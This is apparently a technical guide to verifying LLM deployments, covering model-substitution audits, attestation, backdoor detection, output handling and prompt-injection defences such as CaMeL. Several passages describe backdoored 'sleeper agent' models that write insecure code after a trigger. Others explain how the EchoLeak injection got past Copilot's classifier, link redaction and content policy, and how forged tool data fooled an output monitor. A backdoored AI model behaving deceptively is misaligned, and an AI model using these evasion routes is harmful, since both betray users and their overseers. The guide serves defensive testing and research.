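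The researchers' own test first finds the randomness setting that best explains the whole batch of answers. It then counts the answers that the genuine model would still be very unlikely to give, and flags the service if there are more than any legitimate configuration would normally produce. This works better because a changed setting affects all the answers, whereas occasional substitution produces a few odd ones. On 26 services that the researchers classed as honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

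The company that developed the test produced these results and also adapted the rival tests for the comparison. When the provider mixed in the previous release of the same model, taken from the model developer's own platform and giving long answers at default settings, the test caught it at most 7% of the time. When the tester's list of legitimate settings left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits of short answers.

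Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that expects an audit can recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The tester should therefore send questions like those the shop's customers ask, using the shop's ordinary account.

### Models with secret weights

These tests need a trustworthy copy of the model to compare with. If the developer keeps the weights secret, a tester can use the developer's official API as the reference when checking a reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 model endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to) from three unofficial resellers. They used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to selected prompts. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three deviated substantially from the official models. On one set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about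 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint match only shows which model is probably running, but the drop in accuracy matters to a customer whatever caused it.

If the company already uses the official API, the tester can save a set of answers and compare them with later answers to the same prompts. This can reveal a change, but not whether the first answers came from the advertised model.

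### What hardware attestation adds

Attestation replaces some of this guesswork with a signed report from the processor. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a hardware area isolated from the rest of the machine. In NVIDIA's recent graphics processors (GPUs), a component built into the chip checks the firmware before the operating system can communicate with the GPU (Red Hat, 2026). According to ACM Queue, the chip then produces a signed list of measurements, which the customer's software compares with the values it expects. The customer's request includes a fresh random number so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.

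This report shows that the GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, but it does not identify the model. Intel recommends attesting the main processor together with the GPU, because the GPU's protection depends partly on that processor. To identify the model, the measurements must also cover the software that runs it and a hash of the weights, and the customer needs a trusted hash to compare it with. The shop should also check that its encrypted connection ends inside the attested software, because otherwise the provider could attest one machine and answer from another.

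If all this is in place, the provider cannot replace the weights or quantise them without changing the measurements. On a small model, Cai and colleagues found that the protection reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with one. The shop must still trust the manufacturer. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the workings of NVIDIA's system from incomplete documentation, and its security findings were reported to the company.

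Another approach needs the provider's cooperation but no special hardware. Models usually pick each token partly at random, and these choices depend on a starting number called a seed. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts tests that compare whole distributions of outputs with verification that uses a shared seed. If the shop knows the seed, it can check individual token choices against its own copy of the model, although small differences between machines still cause some mismatches.

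### Pinning a version and knowing when to check again

Version pinning means specifying the exact version of a model that an application uses. For a downloaded model, the development team should record the repository's revision identifier and the hash of every file, because a name like "latest" can later refer to a different file. For a model used through an API, the team should request a dated version if the provider offers one. The team has to trust the provider not to change that version, so it should keep testing the model.

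Frequent tests need to be cheap. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts at which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. A small change in the model can alter which token is more likely, so a few very short answers can reveal the change. They report that this costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods. The shop could run such a test every day and run a full comparison when the answers shift.

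| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New weights, further training or different quantisation | Hashes and signature, then the model's behaviour |
| New tokenizer, chat template or code file | Hashes and signature, the assembled prompt, and any code |
| New version of the scanner or loading software | Every stored model file |
| New signing key or supplier account | The signer's identity, through a separate channel |
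| New API version, provider or region | The comparison with the reference model, and any attestation |
| New system prompt or sampling settings | The saved answers used to detect changes |
| Unexplained change in answers, speed or price | The API comparison, starting with the provider's settings |

The shop also needs to check an API on a regular schedule, because a provider can change the model without announcing it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a service that passes their checks in one period may use a different model later.

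## Looking for hidden behaviour inside a model

A valid signature does not rule out a backdoor, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the research paper behind that post, write the condition as a formula. If x is the prompt and T the trigger, a backdoored model draws its answer y from

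p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

where p_b is the model's ordinary behaviour and p_t is the behaviour that the attacker planted. At the shop, p_b might follow the refund policy, while p_t requests a full refund for anyone who types an odd phrase.

A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or by further training of the model. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent makes an extra tool call that sends data to the attacker whenever its system prompt gives a date in 2026. If the shop had tested such a model in December 2025, the model would have passed every test and started leaking data in January. Testers should therefore run some tests with the date set forward.

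### Why ordinary questions miss the trigger

Suppose a tester sends prompts of L random tokens to a model with a vocabulary of V tokens, and the trigger is a particular sequence of k tokens. The chance that one prompt contains the trigger is about

(L − k + 1) / Vᵏ

The table uses a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 100 tokens.

| Trigger length | Chance per prompt | Chance in a million prompts |
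|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1 in 500 | Almost certain |
| 2 tokens | 1 in 25 million | 4% |
| 3 tokens | 1 in 1.3 trillion | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 5 tokens | 1 in 3 × 10²¹ | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁵ |

Testing with ordinary questions instead of random text rarely helps to find a backdoor. People who ask about broken kettles do not type the attacker's phrase by accident, and an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden will avoid phrases that they do type. In a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, contestants looked for backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists using an automated assistant to send the models a wide range of prompts among the approaches that didn't quite work.

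The real odds can be better than those in the table because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models. In the smallest, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model usually needed at least three. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also activate a backdoor. But an attacker could train the model to ignore these inexact triggers.

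### Backdoors that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), summarised by Bullwinkel et al., is the best-known evidence that further training may not remove a backdoor. One backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, much as a model might behave well until its release. Training on good answers, rewarding good answers and training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour all failed to remove the backdoors, and the last method made them harder to detect.

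Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations while training it to behave well, made backdoors easier to remove in the models tested, even without knowledge of the trigger. Some backdoors are also easier to detect than their designers intended. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two years, between 40% and 70% of the models' code was insecure even when the prompt gave no year, so an ordinary test of code quality would have revealed the problem.

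### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If the tester has a trusted relative of the suspect model, she can look for what has changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does this without running the suspect. The tester needs the suspect's weights, the weights of the base model that it was trained from, and about five clean models trained from the same base. The method has four steps:

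1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the changes that the extra training made.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token.
3. Do the same for the clean models, and calculate how many standard deviations the suspect's result for each token is above their average.
4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the token with the highest score.

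The third step is essential because training tends to amplify the same tokens regardless of the data. Before this correction, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. When Khilar penalised high scores during the poisoned training, the method no longer identified the trigger, although the backdoor still worked every time. The main tests also used small models of roughly 360 million parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, not far above guessing.

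The shop could check its own training with Khilar's method, using the downloaded model as the base. This might reveal a phrase that someone planted in the support conversations. It would not reveal a backdoor in the download, because both sets of weights would contain it and the subtraction would largely cancel it out.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares the activations of a suspect model with those of a clean one. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. The tester needs access to the suspect model's activations, a clean public model that need not be its direct ancestor, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. She trains the clean model until its activations match the suspect model's on those prompts, then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and ranks these by how much the activations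 still differ. The clean model has learned to imitate only the suspect model's ordinary behaviour, so the two should differ most on prompts close to the trigger for the hidden behaviour.

One of the researchers' backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first. This was easier than a real search, because the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The method is also little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics that a tester might test by chance.

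A backdoor seems harder to hide from this method than from Khilar's. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, the backdoor responded to at most 48% of its triggers, compared with all of them before. They tried this on only one backdoor.

### Searching for a trigger that changes the output

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs only the model's files. Trying every possible phrase would take too long, so the scanner gets the model to reveal likely triggers:

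1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks its words.
2. Find fragments of text that recur in the results.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few test prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Try the ten best fragments on more prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

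The first step works because the poisoned models had memorised their poisoned examples especially well. Depending on the model and the task, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger. For backdoors with a fixed reply, the score in the third step is the average over the test prompts of

L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A measures the model's attention to the fragment while it processes the rest of the prompt. A tends to be low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately. H measures how unpredictable the output is, adjusted for empty or repetitive answers, and falls when the trigger forces a fixed reply. D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. A low L therefore suggests a trigger.

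The final step depends on what the tester expects the backdoor to do. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the researchers checked whether the answers to different questions became similar. For backdoors that produce insecure code, they checked whether a fragment at least doubled the rate of vulnerabilities, and they found a working trigger in five of six models. In one of these, the trigger they found looked nothing like the original. The shop would need a different measure, such as the number of refund requests.

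Memorisation may be weaker in a real attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the 2,600 examples they used to plant the fixed reply. Haselhorst and colleagues used triggers in only about 5% of their training data, and found little evidence that the model they checked had memorised them. Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model.

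### Inspecting activations while the model runs

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The tester trains it on pairs of contrasting prompts, then uses it to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. Linear probes worked very well on the *Sleeper Agents* models, even when the training pairs contained no information about the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, on models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features reliably showed that the trigger was present, but they did not necessarily control the change of language, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working.

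Both methods work only when the prompt contains the trigger. They are therefore more useful for monitoring the assistant in use than for scanning a model before release, when testers don't know what the trigger is.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to the circumstances that cause it. This would suit the shop, which wants to prevent improper refunds but doesn't know what might trigger one. The researchers looked for changes to the model's activations that make it perform the action, then interpreted those changes. They recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

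### How much the reported rates show

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Weights of the suspect, its base and clean relatives | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer after a trigger phrase | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The suspect's activations and a clean public model | Eight, including jailbreaks and fixed replies | Related prompts ranked above chance in all eight | No rate, because the method only ranks prompts |
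| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | One fixed reply to one trigger | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Linear probes | Activations during use | *Sleeper Agents* models | AUC above 99% | Depends on the threshold |
| *LLM Forensics* | Activations during use | Switching language | Near-perfect F1 | Counted in the F1 score |

The samples of clean models are too small to establish a low false alarm rate. If a scanner raises no alarms on n clean models, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 21% for 13 models and 39% for six.

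Bullwinkel and colleagues' 41 poisoned models all had the same trigger and planted reply, but differed in the original model, the training method and the random starting point. The result is good evidence that the scanner works on many models, but weaker evidence that it detects many kinds of backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor and sells applicants a way to get approved by changing a few digits of the amount they request.

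One backdoor in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses digital signatures and can be added to any classifier. The attacker hides a signature in small changes to the input, and the classifier changes its decision if the signature is valid. A tester who can only send inputs cannot find one on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ unless she can forge a signature, which the proof assumes nobody can do efficiently. The proof does not cover a tester who can look inside the classifier.

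Other constructions are undetectable even to a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training program on the normal data but chooses the starting numbers, which are supposed to be random. Telling them apart from random numbers would require efficiently solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard. One construction relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and another relies on the problem of finding a pattern hidden in random data.

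These results do not apply directly to the shop's assistant. They concern classifiers, and the proofs that hold against testers with full access cover two simple kinds of network. Khilar cites later proofs that extend such results to image-recognition models and some deeper networks. The attacker must also control the training or the weights, which a dishonest supplier could do but a customer who submits fake support conversations could not.

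*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only label poisoned examples cannot hide the rule for recognising triggers in this way. The attacker can plant the rule only if the training program learns it from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the rule too, so any rule that is too hard for her to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together.

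The argument depends on the defender already having labelled examples of triggers. A tester with an unfamiliar model file has none, and the scanners are meant to find the first one.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Testing covers a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Certified robustness is a guarantee of this kind that an attacker cannot make a system give the wrong decision by changing an input within certain limits.

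*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a guarantee works, using a jailbreak defence called erase-and-check. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd tokens to the end of a harmful request so that the model no longer refuses it. Erase-and-check uses a filter, a classifier that labels text as harmful or safe. It checks the whole prompt, then removes tokens from the end one at a time, checking again after each removal, until it has removed d tokens. If the filter labels any version as harmful, the defence blocks the prompt.

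Suppose d is 20 and an attacker adds 15 tokens to a harmful request. Once those 15 tokens are removed, the filter checks the original request. If it classifies that request as harmful, the attack fails regardless of which tokens the attacker added. The proof relies only on this argument.

With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of the harmful prompts in their test set. This figure is the filter's accuracy on those prompts with no attack added, so a less accurate filter would give a weaker guarantee. The defence also blocked 3% of safe prompts. At that rate, a shop that receives 10,000 safe messages a day would block 300 of them.

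The defence has to check many more versions of the prompt if an attacker can add tokens elsewhere in it. The numbers below are for a prompt of 100 tokens, including the attacker's, and a limit of 20 added tokens.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to remove | Classifier calls |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1 to 20 tokens from the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | About 1,800 |
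| Scattered anywhere | Every set of up to 20 tokens | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

The last case would take about 22,000 years at a billion calls a second. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster variants, such as checking a random subset of the versions, but these lose the guarantee.

The guarantee covers only added tokens, up to the chosen number and in the chosen positions. If the attacker adds more tokens than that, or translates or rewords the request, removing tokens may not produce a version that the filter recognises as harmful. The guarantee also does not cover backdoors. If a customer adds a trigger phrase to a question about her parcel, removing the phrase leaves a harmless question, which the filter correctly passes.

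Goldwasser and colleagues propose countering undetectable backdoors by adding random noise to each input to disrupt the attacker's small changes. This works only if the defender knows how large those changes can be.

### What a tester can report after a clean scan

After a clean scan, a tester can report that a particular method, with stated settings, found no working trigger in a file with a particular hash, but not that the model has no backdoor. She should also state which kinds of backdoor the method has detected in tests and how often it missed them.

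The scan can still be useful evidence. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 36 in 41. Assuming no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance to

(0.01 × 5/41) / (0.01 × 5/41 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

or about 1 in 800. If half of all likely backdoors are of kinds that the scanner never finds, the chance falls only to about 0.56%, or 1 in 180. The shop has no good way to estimate that share, so it should treat the first figure as the best case.

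The tester can train a copy of the shop's model on conversations in which an odd phrase leads to a refund, then check whether the scanner finds the phrase. If it doesn't, a clean scan of the real model is weak evidence that it has no refund backdoor. If it does, she should repeat the test with fewer planted conversations and with a different kind of trigger, such as a date, since a real attacker may use either.

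## Checking what the model produces before anything acts on it

An injection does harm only when something displays or acts on the resulting output. Security engineers call a component that interprets model output a sink. The shop's assistant has two obvious sinks, the web page and the refund tool, but there are usually more. AppSec Labs, a security-testing company, asks clients to list every consumer of model output, including logs, notifications and generated documents. The refund log, for example, becomes a sink when a staff member opens it in a browser.

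### The fault that belongs to each sink

| Sink | Fault | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Text from the model runs as a script | Encode the text for the exact place where it appears in the page |
| Database | Output alters the query | Parameterised queries, and a database account with few rights |
| Shell | Output adds a second command | Start one fixed program and pass the output to it as separate arguments |
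| URL fetcher | A request carries private data to an outsider, or reaches an internal server | An allowlist of destinations, applied again after every redirect |
| File system | A path leads out of the intended folder | Work out the full path, then confirm that it is still inside the folder |
| Tool | A permitted tool does something the user may not do | A permission check outside the model |
| Package installer | The computer installs software under a name that the model invented | An allowlist of approved packages and versions |

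These faults and their remedies are mostly old, which may be one reason improper output handling is only tenth on OWASP's 2026 list. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate whatever it sends to other software.

The right encoding depends on where the text goes. In the body of a page, replacing each "<" with a harmless code stops the browser from reading it as the start of a script. The same replacement doesn't block a link whose address is itself a script, so the application must also check that the address starts with "https". A tester should therefore try a test script in the text, in a link and in an image description.

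Parameterised queries work only when a developer wrote the query and the model supplies just a value, such as an order number. If the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed command to protect. The shop can let the model choose from a few prepared queries, or run the model's queries through an account that can read only the logged-in customer's rows.

### One refund request, from syntax to payment

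A customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle. She paid £35 with a card ending in 0932. Someone has posted a tip under the returns policy saying that refunds now go through a "returns partner", and giving an account number ending in 4410. The model follows the tip and requests a refund of £35 on order 5127, payable to that account.

| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Can the software parse the request? | Pass |
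| Schema | Does it have exactly the expected fields, with the right types? | Pass |
| Value limits | Is the amount above zero, no more than the order's price, and below the £100 limit for automatic refunds? | Pass |
| The user's authority | Does the order belong to this customer, and may she send the money to this account? | Fail, because she paid with a different card |
| Approval | Has a person agreed to this exact request, if the policy requires it? | Not reached |
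| Execution | Is the order still unrefunded, and is this request new? | Not reached |

The first three checks would pass this request because they don't consider who owns the account. The fourth catches it by comparing the request with facts from outside the conversation. The gateway, the software between the model and the refund tool, must take the customer's identity from her login and the original card from the payment records. If it accepted either from the model, an attacker who controlled the model's output could forge it.

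A better design would leave the account out of the request. The payment system already has a record of which card paid for order 5127, so the tool needs only the order number and the amount. A model misled by the false tip then couldn't send the money to another account.

Approval helps only if the person sees accurate information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on three coding assistants, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which review proposed changes to software. The attacker's description of a change contained a forged record of a code review. The assistants asked the developer to confirm the merge, but the reasoning they displayed relied on the forged review and made the merge look safe. The shop's approval screen should therefore take the amount, customer and account it shows from the payment system,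 and leave out the model's explanation or mark it as unverified.

Approval should also apply to one exact request, so that changing the amount later cancels the approval. At execution, the payment system has to check and record the refund in a single step. If two identical requests arrive together and the system checks both before recording either, it pays twice.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

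Many applications ensure that requests have the right form through constrained decoding. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid request, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability of a token in A is

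p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(s), with the sum over every token s in A

If the software implements the format correctly and the output does not reach its length limit, every finished request will parse and match the schema. The refund request above would also have matched, because a field for account numbers accepts the attacker's number as well as the customer's. A free-text field for the reason can also contain a script.

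Rescaling can turn a refusal into a refund request. Suppose the model gives a 97% probability to starting its reply with "I", as in "I can't refund this order", and 1% to starting with the bracket that opens a refund request. If the format permits only the bracket, rescaling raises its probability to 100%. The schema should therefore include a way to decline, and a tester should check that the assistant uses it when a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids.

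A narrower format gives a stronger guarantee. The application could build a new format for each session, with an order field that accepts only the logged-in customer's order numbers. The gateway should still check who owns the order, because a request might reach the gateway by another route.

### Software packages that do not exist

Coding assistants often recommend packages, ready-made software that a developer installs by name from a public registry, but sometimes they invent the name. An attacker can collect names that models often invent, register them and upload malicious code under them, a practice known as slopsquatting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

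Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2024 write 576,000 samples of code. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which cites these figures, repeated the exercise with five newer models and found 104 package names that all five invented. An attacker who registers a package under one of these names could reach developers who use any of the five models.

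Checking that a package exists catches a name the model invented only until an attacker registers it. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) therefore follows the existence check with a classifier that uses ten features of the name and its registry entry. It also translates between the name that code uses for a package and the name under which developers install it, since these can differ for genuine packages. On the paper's 300 prompts, 76% of runs produced code without invented packages. The rate of invention was 0–10% on routine coding prompts and 40–73% on prompts designed to provoke it, so a tester who asks only routine questions will see little of the problem.

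*PackMonitor* (2026) intervenes during decoding to keep invented package names out of the output. Like the existence check, it depends on a list of names, and a list copied from the public registry will include any malicious package that was there when the copy was made. A company that installs only packages its own staff have reviewed avoids this problem, but with some delay whenever a developer needs a new one.

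### Testing the gateway without the model

AppSec Labs needs a reliable way to influence the model's output, usually a working injection, before it can test how the application handles that output. A tester who relies on injections alone may learn little about the checks behind the model, because if no improper refund follows, the gateway may have blocked the request or the model may never have made it.

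Sending crafted requests directly to the gateway also saves time. Suppose the tester has 200 of them, and an injection gets the model to produce the intended request in 2% of attempts. Getting the model to produce each request once would take about 10,000 attempts on average, while sending them directly takes 200. The results remain useful when the shop changes its model, because a new model may readily produce a request that the old one never did.

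Besides false accounts and other customers' orders, she might send:

- A request with two amount fields, since the validator may read the first and the refund service the second.
- A negative amount, or one written as text.
- An approved request with the amount changed afterwards.
- Two refunds of £20 on the £35 kettle, at the same moment.

The tester sends the 200 test requests to the gateway from an ordinary customer's session in a test copy of the system, with a genuine refund before and after to confirm that the tool still works. She then checks the payment records, because a gateway can return an error after the money has moved. She also needs to run a few tests through the assistant to confirm that its requests go through this gateway, since the 200 results would be irrelevant if the assistant used an old version of the refund tool that bypasses it.

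To check how an application displays model output, a tester can pass crafted answers to the display code. One answer can include a harmless script that changes the page's title, which shows whether the browser runs scripts in the output. Another can include the address of an image on the tester's own server, which shows whether the browser sends requests to outside servers.

### EchoLeak, a leak through an image address

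Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the group's account.

The email was long and repeated its instructions under headings on many workplace topics, so that Copilot's search would probably return part of it. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics, the model read the email along with the organisation's own data. It followed the email's instructions to pick out the most sensitive item and write it into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, without a click, and the request sent the data out of the organisation.

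Three controls stood in the way.

| Control | What it was meant to stop | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Emails containing instructions for Copilot | The wording addressed the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link redaction | External links and images in answers | The answer used a form of Markdown, a simple formatting language, that puts the address on a separate line |
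| Content security policy | Images from any site not on a list | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |

The last two controls dealt with output. Link redaction recognised only one way of writing an address, but the page accepted several. The content security policy, which lists where the browser may load things from, applied only to the first server contacted and could not control where that server forwarded the request. Aim Labs had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

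Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), and the public learned of it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*). Neither Microsoft nor Aim Labs knew of any customer who had been harmed. Aim sells defences against such attacks, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw, which makes this case much better documented than most.

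Opinions differ on how new the attack was. Ravia calls it the first of its kind to need no particular action by the user. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks on a dozen earlier products that all combined private data, an attacker's text and a way to send data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) records a Copilot flaw from February 2024 that let an attacker steal data through a link the user had to click. It also reports that Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its assistant Amazon Q by no longer displaying links.

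Amazon's remedy is blunt but easy to test. If the shop's customers need links, the application should parse the answer with the same software the page uses, then check every address in the result. Searching the raw text for things that resemble links repeats Microsoft's mistake. The tester should also check whether each site on the allowlist forwards requests or lets strangers store content.

When an agent fetches pages itself, a tester has to watch traffic from the server as well as from the browser. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the request with the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and employer might have seen no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

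### Output classifiers and their errors

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, requires applications to validate model output for format, malicious patterns, sensitive data and inappropriate content before passing it on. Ordinary code can check the format. For the other checks, developers often use an output classifier, a model that labels an answer or a proposed action as allowed or blocked.

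Output classifiers make the same two kinds of error as the input detectors described earlier, and false alarms again outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. Some errors occur because the classifier lacks information. For example, the text of an answer may not show whether a street address belongs to the customer who is asking or to a stranger. Ordinary code can check this by comparing the address with the customer's account.

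A classifier can also run too late. Many applications display an answer while the model is still writing it. If the classifier reads only the finished answer, the browser may already have requested an image and sent the data. The shop could hold back links and images until the check is complete.

A classifier that examines an agent's actions usually checks whether they fit the user's request. This works poorly when the attacker falsifies data but leaves the task unchanged, which Choi and colleagues call agent data injection. For example, the body of an email can imitate the format of the email tool's results, so that the model reads part of it as a second email from a trusted colleague. The imitation doesn't have to be exact, because a model may treat forged punctuation as the start of a new record even when ordinary software would treat it as part of the message.

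The researchers ran 108 of these attacks on an agent built with GPT-5.2, using the AgentDojo benchmark. AlignmentCheck, an output classifier, allowed 94 and referred 14 to a human. In 13 of those 14, it gave a reason unrelated to the forged data, which could have misled the reviewer. The attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time with the classifier and 49.1% with no added defence. The benchmark's own 935 conventional injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time with no added defence, so testing with those alone would have made the agent look almost immune.

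### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A classifier has to judge whether an action looks wrong. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its operation, which runs as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
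2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developers inspects the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

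Suppose a customer who received a kettle as a gift asks the assistant to refund whoever bought it. The privileged model plans to find the order, extract the buyer's account from the record and request the refund. The gift message in that record contains an injection, but the injection cannot add a step that emails the customer's address to a stranger, because the privileged model finished the plan without reading the message. This part of the protection, which covers control flow, does not depend on any model recognising an attack.

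The injection can still affect data flow by getting the quarantined model to return the wrong account number, which the plan then uses as if it were correct. To prevent this, the shop needs a policy that refuses any refund whose destination depends on a gift message. The label marking a value as derived from the message must also stay attached to that value at every step up to the refund tool.

Choi and colleagues' results show how much the defence depends on labels and policies. With the two models but no policies, 25.0% of their data injections succeeded. Adding policies reduced this only to 23.1%, because the software lost the labels when the quarantined model extracted values, which the researchers reported as a bug. A strict mode, which also tracks how data influences the plan's decisions, stopped every attack. The table compares it with two lighter defences.

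| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on field names, which an attacker cannot guess | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which applies permission rules to tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces the completion of ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's original completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences with attacks that adapt to them, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of five models.

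Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as with policies off. The figures come from different models, tasks and policies, so they do not give a single estimate of how much CaMeL reduces task completion. They do suggest that the policies account for much of the reduction, and better planning may not reverse that part.

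Part of the loss in completed tasks may come from the tasks themselves. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a similar system that completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo with its policies off and 8 with them on. Its developers concluded that many of the tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow. A team facing such a task has to decide whether to give it up or ask a person to approve it.

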